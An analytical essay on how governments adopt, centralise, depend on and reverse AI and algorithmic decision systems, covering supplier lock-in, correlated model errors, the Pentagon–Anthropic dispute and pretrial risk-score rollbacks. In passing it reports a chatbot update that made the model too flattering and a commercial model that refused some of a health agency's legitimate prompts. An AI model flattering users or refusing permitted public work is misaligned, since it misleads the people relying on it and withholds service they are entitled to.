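A government can become less dependent on a supplier at one layer and stay just as dependent at another. StateChat switched models but remained the same application. Cloud companies now sell models from several developers, which makes it easier to switch models but gives customers another reason to stay with the same cloud company. In 2025, OpenAI and the software company SAP announced a version of ChatGPT for German public bodies that would run in a cloud under German management. The cloud uses Microsoft's technology and the model is American, so Germany would control where the data goes but not how the model works.

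Dependence also takes a different form at each layer. A chip supplier can refuse to sell more chips, but the chips a ministry already owns will keep working for years, and the supplier has no part in the decisions the ministry makes with them. A company that hosts a model can change the model's answers or switch it off within a day.

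## Whether decisions move to the centre of government

We need to look at centralisation separately from the concentration of suppliers, because either can happen without the other. A country that writes its own benefits software and uses no foreign supplier can still move decisions from thousands of local officials to one office in the capital. Conversely, some American counties share the Public Safety Assessment but set their own rules for using its scores. Centralisation can happen within an agency, when head office decides what caseworkers used to decide, or between levels of government, when a state or national authority takes over decisions from towns and counties.

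### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how decisions moved to the centre in large Dutch agencies. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and have wide discretion over each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, they work through a computer that proposes or makes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and its designers have taken over much of the caseworkers' discretion.

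Student grants are one of their two main examples. Until the mid-1960s, if a student's parents ran a small shop and kept poor accounts, an official would estimate their income and set the grant. The official might also ask the student's dean about academic progress, and a superior had to sign the decision. Some officials used this freedom badly. They decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student didn't need a grant.

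At first, computers only stored records and printed decisions, but automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. Printing decisions required fixed categories, which required a standard assessment based on standard information. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law laid down the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms and the computer made the decisions.

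From about 1996 the agency began to do without the clerks as well. Students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency was linking its system to tax and municipal records. The system could then take the shopkeepers' income straight from the tax authority, and whoever had chosen which income figure it used would have largely decided the claim before the student applied.

| Stage | What happens to the claim | Who can change the outcome, short of a court |
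|---|---|---|
| Street level | An official estimates the parents' income and sets the grant | The official, or the superior who signs |
| Screen level, early 1980s | The computer proposes a grant | The official, by rejecting the proposal |
| Screen level, after 1986 | A clerk enters the form and the computer decides | Objections staff, if the student complains |
| System level | The system gathers the data and decides | Designers beforehand, objections staff afterwards |

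On the scale of delegation, the claim moved from human judgement to a default and then to an automatic decision. Each choice also came to affect many more people. If 500 officials each handle 400 claims a year, one official's reading of "income" affects 400 students, while a designer's reading affects all 200,000. An administrative court once rejected the Dutch system's interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses. A ruling like that can correct every similar claim at once, but only after somebody notices the problem and sues.

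Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this. One is that software cannot look out of the window to see whether a student came by car. They also cite research which found that decisions were legally sounder when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily, so partly automating a decision may be worse than leaving it entirely to software or to an official. But software applies its rules even to people whose circumstances the designers never considered. Since designers are in effect writing rules, Bovens and Zouridis want parliament to be able to check how designers translate a law into code.

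Two Dutch agencies are too few to establish how common this sequence is, and the student grants agency was still building its new system when the researchers wrote. The researchers expect the change mainly in agencies that handle thousands of similar cases, especially if the agency is already centralised and the law consists of if/then rules. Laws that require officials to weigh several interests are harder to automate. *Digital discretion*, a review of research on technology and frontline officials, also concludes that the scope of street-level bureaucracy is shrinking, but that the effects depend partly on policymakers and on how professionalised the frontline staff are.

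Language models could weaken one of these limits. Dutch officials sometimes had to judge whether a student's parents were unwilling to pay, which is hard to reduce to if/then rules. A ministry could now give a model one written instruction and have it read every family's explanation. I think this makes it possible to centralise decisions that older software could not handle, although the model might apply the instruction less predictably than a decision tree.

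### When local policies move up

Policies can also move between levels of government. Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, studied whether American cities' antismoking rules led states to pass their own between 1975 and 2000. They expected two opposing effects. In a snowball effect, local laws make a state law more likely, because state politicians see that the policy works or restaurant owners want restaurants in the next town to follow the same rule. In a pressure-valve effect, they make it less likely, because the people who cared most already have what they wanted.

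Across all states, local laws had no clear effect. When Shipan and Volden took account of how professional each legislature was, both effects appeared. Their index of professionalism, based on pay, staff and session length, runs from 0 to 1. Their estimate of how local laws change the log of the odds that a state adopts a law in a given year is

(−4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism) × share of the population under local laws

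If local laws come to cover 30% of a state's people, the odds of a state law fall by about 61% in a state with a professionalism score of 0.1 and slightly more than triple in a state with a score of 0.6. The pressure valve, which lowers the odds, and the opposing effect cancel out at a score of about 0.32. The pressure valve was stronger in just over half of the states.

In states where legislators had no salary, the yearly chance of a state law on smoking in restaurants fell from 4% to almost zero as local rules went from covering none of the population to covering half. Where legislators earned $70,000, it rose from under 2% to over 16%. Influential health groups also seemed to turn local laws into state ones, perhaps because they could point to the local examples. But when Shipan and Volden analysed each type of law separately, this result was statistically significant only for limits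 on selling cigarettes outside their original packs.

National politics can make states more or less likely to adopt their own policies. After Congress threatened in 1992 to withhold some funding from states that failed to stop cigarette sales to minors, the odds that a state would restrict out-of-package sales tripled. But a 2015 study by McCann, Shipan and Volden, summarised in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, found that mere discussion in Congress made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to pass their own reforms. The researchers suggest that these states may have hoped Congress would deal with the issue for them.

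For AI, a snowball effect might start with a few large counties that use software to sort benefit claims. Legislative staff study the results, other counties ask for the same tool, and the state introduces one system for all counties. A pressure valve effect would occur if the biggest counties already had software that suited them and stopped asking the state for help. Smaller counties might then be too weak to get a state system by themselves. Restrictions could follow either path. A city that limits automated benefit decisions might inspire a state law, or it might satisfy the campaigners who would otherwise have fought for one.

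Nobody appears to have tested this for government decision systems, and the smoking results may not carry over. A city loses little when its state adopts a smoking rule the city already has, but a county that has paid for software and trained its staff has good reason to resist a different state system. But a state can also save money by spreading the cost of one system over all its counties, which it can't do with smoking rules. A legislature's professionalism may also matter less where agencies can buy software without a new law.

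### Thirty American deployments

The United States shows little sign so far of a single national system. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared 30 cases, ten each from federal, state and municipal government, and found no unified regime. It classed systems as "control" if they mainly detect violations, monitor people or restrict access to services, and as "support" if they mainly help staff or widen access.

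| Level | Control | Support | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| State | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Municipal | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Dedyaev concludes that federal agencies use AI mostly for control, cities use it mostly for support, and states combine the two. The contrast between cities and federal agencies is plausible, since cities issue building permits while federal agencies guard borders and collect taxes. But the federal result depends on a very small margin, and one of the five systems classed as control helps the Postal Service sort mail and find lost parcels, which seems closer to support.

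The state group is also a poor guide to what states do. Two of its ten cases are Colorado and Texas laws regulating AI, two are county homelessness programmes, and one is a set of facial recognition cameras run by a downtown development authority. Dedyaev did not choose the cases to be representative. A comparison at one point in time also can't show whether decisions are moving from one level to another.

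At New York State's labour department, software gives unemployment claims a risk score and can suspend or deny payment, often before any official has looked at the claim. Seattle's permit software checks building plans for missing information and possible breaches of the code, but inspectors still decide. Cities mostly bought a separate tool for each problem, and the tools rarely worked together. This limits centralisation for now, but it also leaves each city more dependent on its vendors.

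### Merged records and shared platforms

Linking databases can centralise decisions even if every agency keeps its own staff. Bovens and Zouridis point out that if a student grants office takes income data from the tax authority, the two agencies must agree on how to define income. If the tax figure is two years old and a parent has since lost their job, a grants officer who once accepted a recent payslip may now have to use the old figure, and whoever manages the link decides whether to allow exceptions.

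The United States has begun to link many more records. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another and to seek full access to data from state programmes that receive federal money, with the stated aim of finding waste and fraud. The Agriculture Department then demanded that the states, which administer food aid, hand over recipients' personal details. A group of states sued, and in October 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the department from enforcing its demand against them. Federalism slowed centralisation in this case because the states held the records and could go to court. A regional office of a national ministry would usually have had to comply.

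Governments can share records without putting them all in one place. Since 2001, Estonian agencies have used a data exchange called X-Road to query one another's databases, while each agency keeps its own. Shared data can also help local staff. Los Angeles County combines health, housing and social service records to predict which households are likely to lose their homes, and staff contact those households to offer help. The same records could help an agency cut people off from services, so the rules for using shared records matter as much as the ability to share them.

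Shared AI platforms raise a similar issue. A government can centralise its infrastructure and still use several suppliers, as the US Defense Department did in 2022 when it chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle for the military's shared cloud, after an earlier plan to rely on one company had collapsed. In August 2025 the General Services Administration launched USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try models from several companies for free. The Emirates' FedAI goes further because it is also meant to run agencies' AI agents.

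The office that runs such a platform can choose the models, set limits on their use and change them for everyone. This gives the office little power over a benefits decision if officials use the platform only to summarise letters, but a great deal if the platform also holds the instructions that an agent follows when it approves or refuses a claim. A government could run one platform centrally and still leave each agency, or each town, to write and publish its own instructions.

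### Staff who start before the centre does

Much of the everyday use of AI began with staff rather than ministries. For example, Silva and colleagues surveyed local officials in Pennsylvania and found that most were already using it without a policy.

This kind of adoption can give some discretion back to front-line staff. A clerk who asks a chatbot to explain a zoning rule can reword the question, ignore the answer or ask a colleague instead. But two clerks may get different advice on the same case, which head office will probably dislike, and managers have good reason to worry about confidential records. An approved chatbot with standard instructions would deal with both problems, but it would also let the centre see and shape work that it previously left alone. Unofficial use could then lead to a central system by showing that staff want one. It could also reduce the pressure for one if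 managers decide that the free tools are good enough.

### Who gains when governments computerise

*The Interests Served by Technological Reform* (Kraemer and Dutton, 1979) examined whether computing had shifted power to managers, technical experts or elected politicians in 42 American cities in 1976. Investigators interviewed officials, studied records and judged whether each type of official had gained or lost influence. Planners and managers had each gained influence in about 27% of the cities, and mayors in 19%. City councils were the exception, gaining influence in 5% of the cities and losing it in 20%.

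Kraemer and Dutton concluded that computing mostly reinforces whoever is already in control. It tended to help the mayor in cities with a strong mayor, and the manager in cities run by an appointed manager. In larger cities, where departments already had more independence, it favoured planners and departments over the top manager. The evidence is limited because the investigators visited at one point in time and had to judge how influence had changed.

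Later research mostly supported this. In *Information Technology and Administrative Reform* (2003), Kraemer and King reviewed several decades of mainly American studies and found that computers had changed organisational structures little, though they seemed to make centralised organisations somewhat more centralised. They attribute this to senior managers, who decide how to use the technology and seldom choose to reduce their own power. When middle managers controlled those decisions, they tended to increase their own numbers, whereas top managers tended to cut middle managers' jobs, especially when money was short.

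If AI follows this pattern, it will centralise decisions most in governments that are already centralised, such as the Emirates, and less in federations such as the United States. The pattern offers only limited reassurance, because elected councils lost influence more often than they gained it, so voters' representatives can become weaker even when the overall structure hardly changes. The older systems also mostly gave officials information, while newer ones can do the officials' work. Dutch student grants were a national responsibility before and after computerisation, but almost all the officials who once judged each claim had gone.

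## Shared errors and supplier control

When many public bodies use the same model, its mistakes can harm the same people at every body they apply to. The supplier also gains some control over how all those bodies work. Measuring the model's average accuracy does not detect either problem.

Suppose 10,000 people are each entitled to housing aid, a disability benefit and a training grant from three different agencies, and each agency wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, about 10 people will be rejected by all three agencies (10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the agencies share a model that errs on the same people each time, 1,000 people will be.

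| Wrongful rejections per person | People, if errors are independent | People, if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,290 | 9,000 |
| One | 2,430 | 0 |
| Two | 270 | 0 |
| Three | 10 | 1,000 |

The agencies make 3,000 wrongful rejections in both cases, so the average error rate is the same. Sharing even leaves more people with no wrongful rejection. But someone who loses all three payments may have nothing to live on, whereas a person who loses only one can often get by on the other two.

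### People whom every system rejects

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a systemic failure when a person gets a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. To measure how far such failures exceed chance, they divide the observed rate by the rate that independent errors would produce. In the example, the ratio is 1 for the independent agencies and 100 (0.1 / 0.001) for those that share a model.

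Agencies that rely on people rarely have a ratio of 1 either, because officials find the same cases difficult and often have the same prejudices. Suppose a tenth of applicants have unusual documents, and each agency's staff wrongly reject 55% of them but only 5% of everyone else. Each agency's average error rate is still 10%, but all three wrongly reject the same 17 or so people in every 1,000, for a ratio of about 17. A shared model can therefore make repeated rejection much more common, but the increase is smaller than a comparison with independent officials would suggest.

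Different AI systems can fail the same people. On three datasets used in research on algorithmic fairness, Bommasani and colleagues found that this happened more often when the systems were trained on the same data. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss much of it.

The results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks. Repeated failure was more common when developers trained only a simple final layer on top of the model than when they retrained the whole model. The experiments used models that are now old and small. But many agencies adapt a chatbot only by writing instructions for it, which changes the model even less, so I expect agencies using the same chatbot to make fairly similar errors.

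### How alike current models' errors are

Buying from different suppliers may not protect a government from shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and a smaller group on a task with résumés. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any link between the models. More accurate models also had more similar errors, and those are the models governments are most likely to buy.

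A test on Colombian law is closer to government work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If a question has three wrong answers, two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time.

Voting among the models did not solve the problem. The majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often did not win the vote. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on only about 0.4% of questions.

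These tests use exam questions, and a well-written wrong answer can fool many human candidates too, so the tests don't show whether models' errors are more alike than caseworkers' are. An agency could find out by giving the same past cases to several models and a few experienced officials. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that would suit this. Among the cases that at least one of two models gets wrong, the score is the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If at least one model is wrong on 40 cases and both make the same mistake on 10 of them, the score is 25%. A second model with a score near 100% would add almost nothing as a check on the first.

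### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone worse off

So far, the shared model has been no more accurate than the separate ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each decision-maker's own staff. They studied employers who hire from the same pool of applicants, as in this small example.

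Two hospitals each want to hire one surgeon from the same three applicants. One applicant is outstanding and the others are ordinary. Each hospital's staff rank the outstanding surgeon first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. An algorithm available to both does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%. The hospitals choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available.

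1. If both rely on their own staff, the hospital that chooses first misses the outstanding surgeon 40% of the time. The other hospital then has a separate ranking of the two who are left, and misses the surgeon 30% of the time. Both miss in 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, of cases, so each hospital has a 44% chance of hiring the surgeon.
2. If one hospital switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 50.5% and its rival's falls to 40.5%.
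3. The rival does better by switching too, which raises its chance from 40.5% to 42.5%.
4. Both hospitals now use one ranking, and both miss the surgeon whenever it puts the surgeon last, which happens 15% of the time. Each has a 42.5% chance, less than the 44% it had when neither used the algorithm.

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and what the hospitals lose is the benefit of a second opinion.

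Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on a ranking is better on average than the second. An employer choosing second then does better with a fresh ranking than with the next name on its rival's list. The second is that an employer choosing second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, which is more likely to leave a good applicant available. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both employers would choose and that would leave them both worse off than if both had used human evaluators.

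The theorem doesn't apply to every better algorithm. If the hospitals' algorithm always ranked the outstanding surgeon first, one of the hospitals would always hire that surgeon. The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, sharing an algorithm reduces the total value of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three employers, each employer's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. In some versions of the model, sharing makes no difference or helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it studied.

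Most government decisions don't fit the model. When one office approves a disability claim, it doesn't take the claimant away from another office, so a more accurate shared AI system means fewer errors in total. The model fits better where public bodies choose from a limited pool, as when hospitals hire surgeons, research councils pick projects or countries compete for skilled migrants.

Second opinions matter much more widely, because governments rely on appeals and audits to catch mistakes. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims, all of those claimants appeal, and a separate appeals body repeats a tenth of the errors. Only 1% of valid claims are still refused. If the appeals body relies on the same model as the office and gets the same answers, the figure stays at 10%.

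### What agencies gain by sharing

Rare errors are easier to find when agencies share a model. Suppose a model mishandles one case in 2,000, perhaps those in which the claimant has two nationalities. An agency that tests it on 1,000 cases has about a 39% chance of seeing the error. If ten agencies each test the same model on 1,000 different cases and pool their results, the chance is over 99%. Once someone reports the fault, the supplier can repair it for all ten.

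Sharing a model lowers costs and, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, lets everyone who uses it benefit from an improvement. A small town could not pay for the testing that a national model can get.

Shared software can also treat people more equally. Two families with the same income should get the same housing aid even if they live in different counties, but separate offices often fail to ensure this. A common system removes the kind of discretion that Dutch officials used when they gave a girl a smaller student grant because she could sew. Equal treatment can still be wrong, but an error is easier to prove when it is consistent.

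Agencies can get some of these benefits without using the same model. They can pool test cases, publish the faults they find and agree on common rules. They can also share a model for first decisions and have appeals heard by people or by a system shown to make different errors.

### What a supplier can change

A supplier's control depends greatly on where the model runs. If the supplier hosts it, the supplier can change the model while the agency's contract, screens and instructions stay the same. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering and agreeable. A similar change in a benefits assistant could make it too willing to accept a claimant's account or an official's suspicion. Agencies can often ask for a fixed version, but suppliers eventually retire those versions.

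Updates can also cause outages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, and the US Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public for the day. The case shows how a single mistake can stop many separate organisations at once, although the software was not a decision system. During an outage, an agency can process urgent claims by hand only if it still has trained caseworkers.

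Price rises give an agency more time to switch suppliers, though not always enough. After Broadcom bought the software company VMware in 2023, it replaced permanent licences with subscriptions, which cost many customers far more. The Dutch agency that manages the country's main roads and waterways wanted to stop using VMware but could not move its systems quickly. In 2025 a court in The Hague ordered Broadcom to keep supporting the agency for up to two years while it switched.

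Suppliers can also withdraw a service, sometimes because their own government requires it. In June 2026, American restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models from all users. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but a foreign ministry whose visa system depended on one of those models would have had to find a replacement immediately.

Even a supplier's ordinary safety rules can interfere with public work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The agency needed the company's help to continue, even though it had done nothing wrong.

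### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The same court order gives an unusually detailed account of a dispute over a supplier's terms. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

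On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. After Anthropic refused, President Trump imposed the government-wide ban, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

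The General Services Administration removed Claude from its USAi platform the same day. Three days later, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", though this work would have been more useful before the dispute.

The Pentagon took longer to remove Anthropic's products. In early March it gave its offices 180 days, until the beginning of September. On 11 September, officials were still planning to finish moving classified work off them by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026), citing a BBC report of 5 October, said that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and that the delay happened because Claude was part of several systems. The department was using more AI from Google, xAI and OpenAI instead.

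Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir supplies one of the systems that used Claude, so it has an interest in making the change sound easy. Still, the Pentagon did replace a model in sensitive systems in about seven months. That is slow compared with the State Department's chatbot, but it shows that the Pentagon was not permanently locked in.

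The exclusion stands for now, but the legal outcome is still open. The California judge who ruled against the government-wide ban in August found that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own suppliers. The appeals court in Washington that sided with the Pentagon in September applied a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

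### Dependence as a constraint and a check

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the government's position on democratic grounds. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The concern extends well beyond the military, since few voters would want a software company to decide which benefit claims a ministry may examine.

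In this case, though, the company had less control than the argument implies. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic's main power was to refuse new terms or decline to supply the next model. A company that hosts a model for a welfare ministry would have much more control.

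The refusal could also protect citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state's need for human staff has given citizens a similar protection. An order to watch the whole population once required thousands of officials, some of whom might have refused or told a newspaper. If software does most of the watching, the company that supplies it may be one of the few parties outside government still able to refuse.

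This check proved weak because it could not stop the Pentagon from buying other models, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI said publicly that it shared Anthropic's limits, but a government can keep looking until it finds a company that doesn't, or run an open-weight model itself. The refusal would have had more force if Claude had been impossible to replace. But an irreplaceable supplier could also demand higher prices or conditions that most citizens oppose, so I would not want to rely on consolidation for protection against the state. A law against mass surveillance would bind the government whichever model it used, and voters could change that law.

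## How adoption is refused, reversed or limited

Governments sometimes reject decision systems, withdraw them or reduce their authority. Several American states pulled back on pretrial risk scores while other places were still adopting them.

### Four states that pulled back

Alaska and Utah mainly repealed rules that favoured release and kept their pretrial scores, although Wenzelburger and König list them as having repealed their pretrial tools. Wenzelburger and König also list Iowa and Idaho as states that halted the introduction of a tool.

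A 2016 Alaskan law tied bail decisions to a risk assessment score. The law presumed release without cash bail, and a judge could override that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that no other condition would be enough. The legislature changed this in 2019 by passing HB 49. The Alaska Department of Law's *HB 49* (2019) explains that judges may still consider the score, but it no longer controls the standard for release. In 2024 the Alaska Legislature's *Alaska Stat. § 33.07.010* still required a risk assessment for every defendant in custody after an arrest. The score thus moved down one step on the scale of delegation, from setting a default to giving advice.

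Utah's courts introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2018. A 2020 law required judges to release low-level offenders under the least restrictive suitable conditions. The Utah Legislature's *Pretrial Detention Amendments* (2021) removed that requirement and a presumption of release for certain offences. Advancing Pretrial's *Implementing the PSA* still lists Utah as using the PSA statewide. In 2024 Utah also barred courts from relying solely on a score or algorithm when deciding pretrial release, sentencing and parole, according to AGORA's *Utah H.B. 366* (2024).

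Iowa gave up its tool, the Public Safety Assessment. Four counties began piloting it in January 2018, and that spring State Representative Gary Worthan added a clause to a budget bill to end the pilot. Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed the clause but told state agencies to stop taking part after December, a year earlier than planned. Judges relied on the state corrections department for the data behind each score, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts* (2019), so they could not easily continue without the department. The following year Reynolds let a similar clause stand, according to *Q regarding end to public safety assessment* (Belin, 2019), a journalist's email to the governor's office.

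Idaho passed a law in 2019 that opened the data and documents behind pretrial tools to public inspection. The law restricted how the state could use such tools but did not ban them.

### Politics, money and a few bad cases

These reversals are weak evidence that governments learn from results. König and Wenzelburger (2021), in *When Politicization Stops Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, examined three states that halted or heavily restricted pretrial tools. They found that political conflict was central to these decisions and that the tools' technical properties and performance mattered less.

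In Iowa, Worthan argued that courts had released some people they should have held, including one in Polk County whose only supervision was a monthly phone call, according to the radio station KSCJ. Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds veto spares Polk County justice reform program* (2018) reported that Worthan also acknowledged talking to people in the bail bond business, which loses customers when courts release people without cash bail. In Utah, the bail bond industry lobbied heavily against the 2020 law, and the sheriffs' association supported its repeal. Several county attorneys and public defenders opposed the repeal, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Utah attorneys slam bill to repeal bail reform*.

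A new crime by one released defendant is weak evidence against a tool. Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and police later arrest 60 of them for new crimes. A tool that cut this to 50 would be an improvement, but voters would hear about the 50, and nobody could identify the ten crimes it had prevented. Judges also don't always follow the tool's recommendations. A few months into the pilot in Scott County, Iowa, they had followed them only 35% of the time.

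Governments can copy a rejection on thin evidence. In 2018 Susana Martinez, then governor of New Mexico, warned Utahns that the tool had had "devastating results" in her state. But New Mexico's crime rate had begun to rise before its bail reform, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah courts quietly rolled out a new way* (2018). Martinez repeated the warning in a 2020 video that state lawmakers saw, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2021). Utah risked reading too much into a supposed failure, much as Latin American reformers had expected too much from Chile's early success with private pensions.

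Funding was also a problem, because courts that release more people need staff to supervise them. KUER (2021) reported that a planned pretrial programme in Utah had about $175,000 of the $500,000 it needed to start.

The scores continued to spread elsewhere despite this. Butte County in California adopted the PSA in 2024. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) describes risk assessments as widely used in bail, sentencing and parole.

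### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records from different public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union confederation joined them.

In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It found that the law did not fairly balance the aim of preventing fraud against the intrusion into people's lives. The court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* describes the system's use as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The law lost its binding force, and the government did not appeal.

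The claimants won without having to show that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. A court that treats secrecy itself as a defect can act before a system causes harm on the scale of Robodebt or the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, said the ruling set a strong precedent for other courts, according to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). But the court rejected one law, not fraud detection in general. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on sharing data to fight fraud and organised crime.

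### City bans that did and didn't last

In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. Oakland later banned predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Wood reports in StateScoop that the city's chief privacy officer wanted a "flat-out ban" so that Oakland would not have to repeat the debate for every new product.

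Some places soon relaxed their bans. New Orleans prohibited facial recognition in 2020, but in 2022, after a sharp rise in murders, it let police use the technology to investigate violent crime. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval. A year later, the state allowed it for specified purposes if the software met an accuracy standard. Bans can also have gaps. San Francisco's covers the city's own departments, but its police have sometimes asked other agencies to run searches for them.

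When New Orleans let its police use facial recognition again, it required them to report on their use of it, and Virginia required its police forces to publish policies. These changes therefore don't necessarily mean that the bans failed. But a council can undo its own ban with a simple vote, so a ban may last only until the next rise in crime.

### What made reversal possible

The American states could weaken or drop their pretrial risk scores without disrupting the courts, because judges still decided who went free. The PSA was also free to use, and Iowa was still only piloting it. The Netherlands had courts that could overturn a law and organisations with the money and expertise to sue. Evidence of harm helped end Australia's Robodebt, but a few disputed releases were enough to end Iowa's pilot.

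Newer AI systems will meet some of these conditions. A chatbot that drafts letters is easy to withdraw because the staff who wrote the letters are still there. Agencies can also switch models, as the State Department did within weeks when it had to replace Claude. An agent that handles benefit claims from start to finish is much harder to withdraw. Suppose 500 officials used to decide 200,000 claims a year, and the agency keeps 50 of them after automating. If a court suspends the system for three months, about 50,000 claims will arrive and the remaining officials can decide only 5,000.

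A judge who knows that suspending the system will make 45,000 families wait may hesitate to do so, or may give the agency a long time to fix it. A shutdown may also hurt more people than the system wrongs. I think this makes staffing the most important of these conditions, because it affects whether the others work in practice.

General-purpose AI is also harder to challenge in court. SyRI had its own law, which the claimants could attack. But a ministry can give its staff an AI assistant through an ordinary software contract, and a claimant may never know that the assistant influenced a decision. France's duty to disclose and explain algorithm-driven decisions helps only if officials recognise and record when the assistant affected the result.

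### How safeguards spread

Governments copy restrictions too. In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki launched public registers of the algorithms they used, describing each system's purpose, data and human oversight. The two cities and seven other places, including Barcelona, Brussels and Rotterdam, later produced a common format for such registers through the network Eurocities. The Dutch national government opened its own register in 2022. The shared format is good evidence that the cities influenced one another, while similar rules alone would not be.

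The EU's AI Act took registration, a voluntary local practice, and made it compulsory for some public uses of AI in 27 countries. Public bodies will have to register the high-risk systems they use, although the entries for policing and migration will not be public. They must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*). Suppliers could carry some of these safeguards to customers outside Europe through the California effect.

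A register can also be symbolic, since a government can get credit for openness while leaving out its most controversial systems. The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers each began with only a handful of entries. A register is much more useful if agencies must list a system before using it.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of the duties it imposes. The main dates for governments are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

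| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including social scoring and predicting crime solely from a person's profile |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as benefits, policing and migration, postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |
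| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | The deadline for AI components of certain large EU databases |

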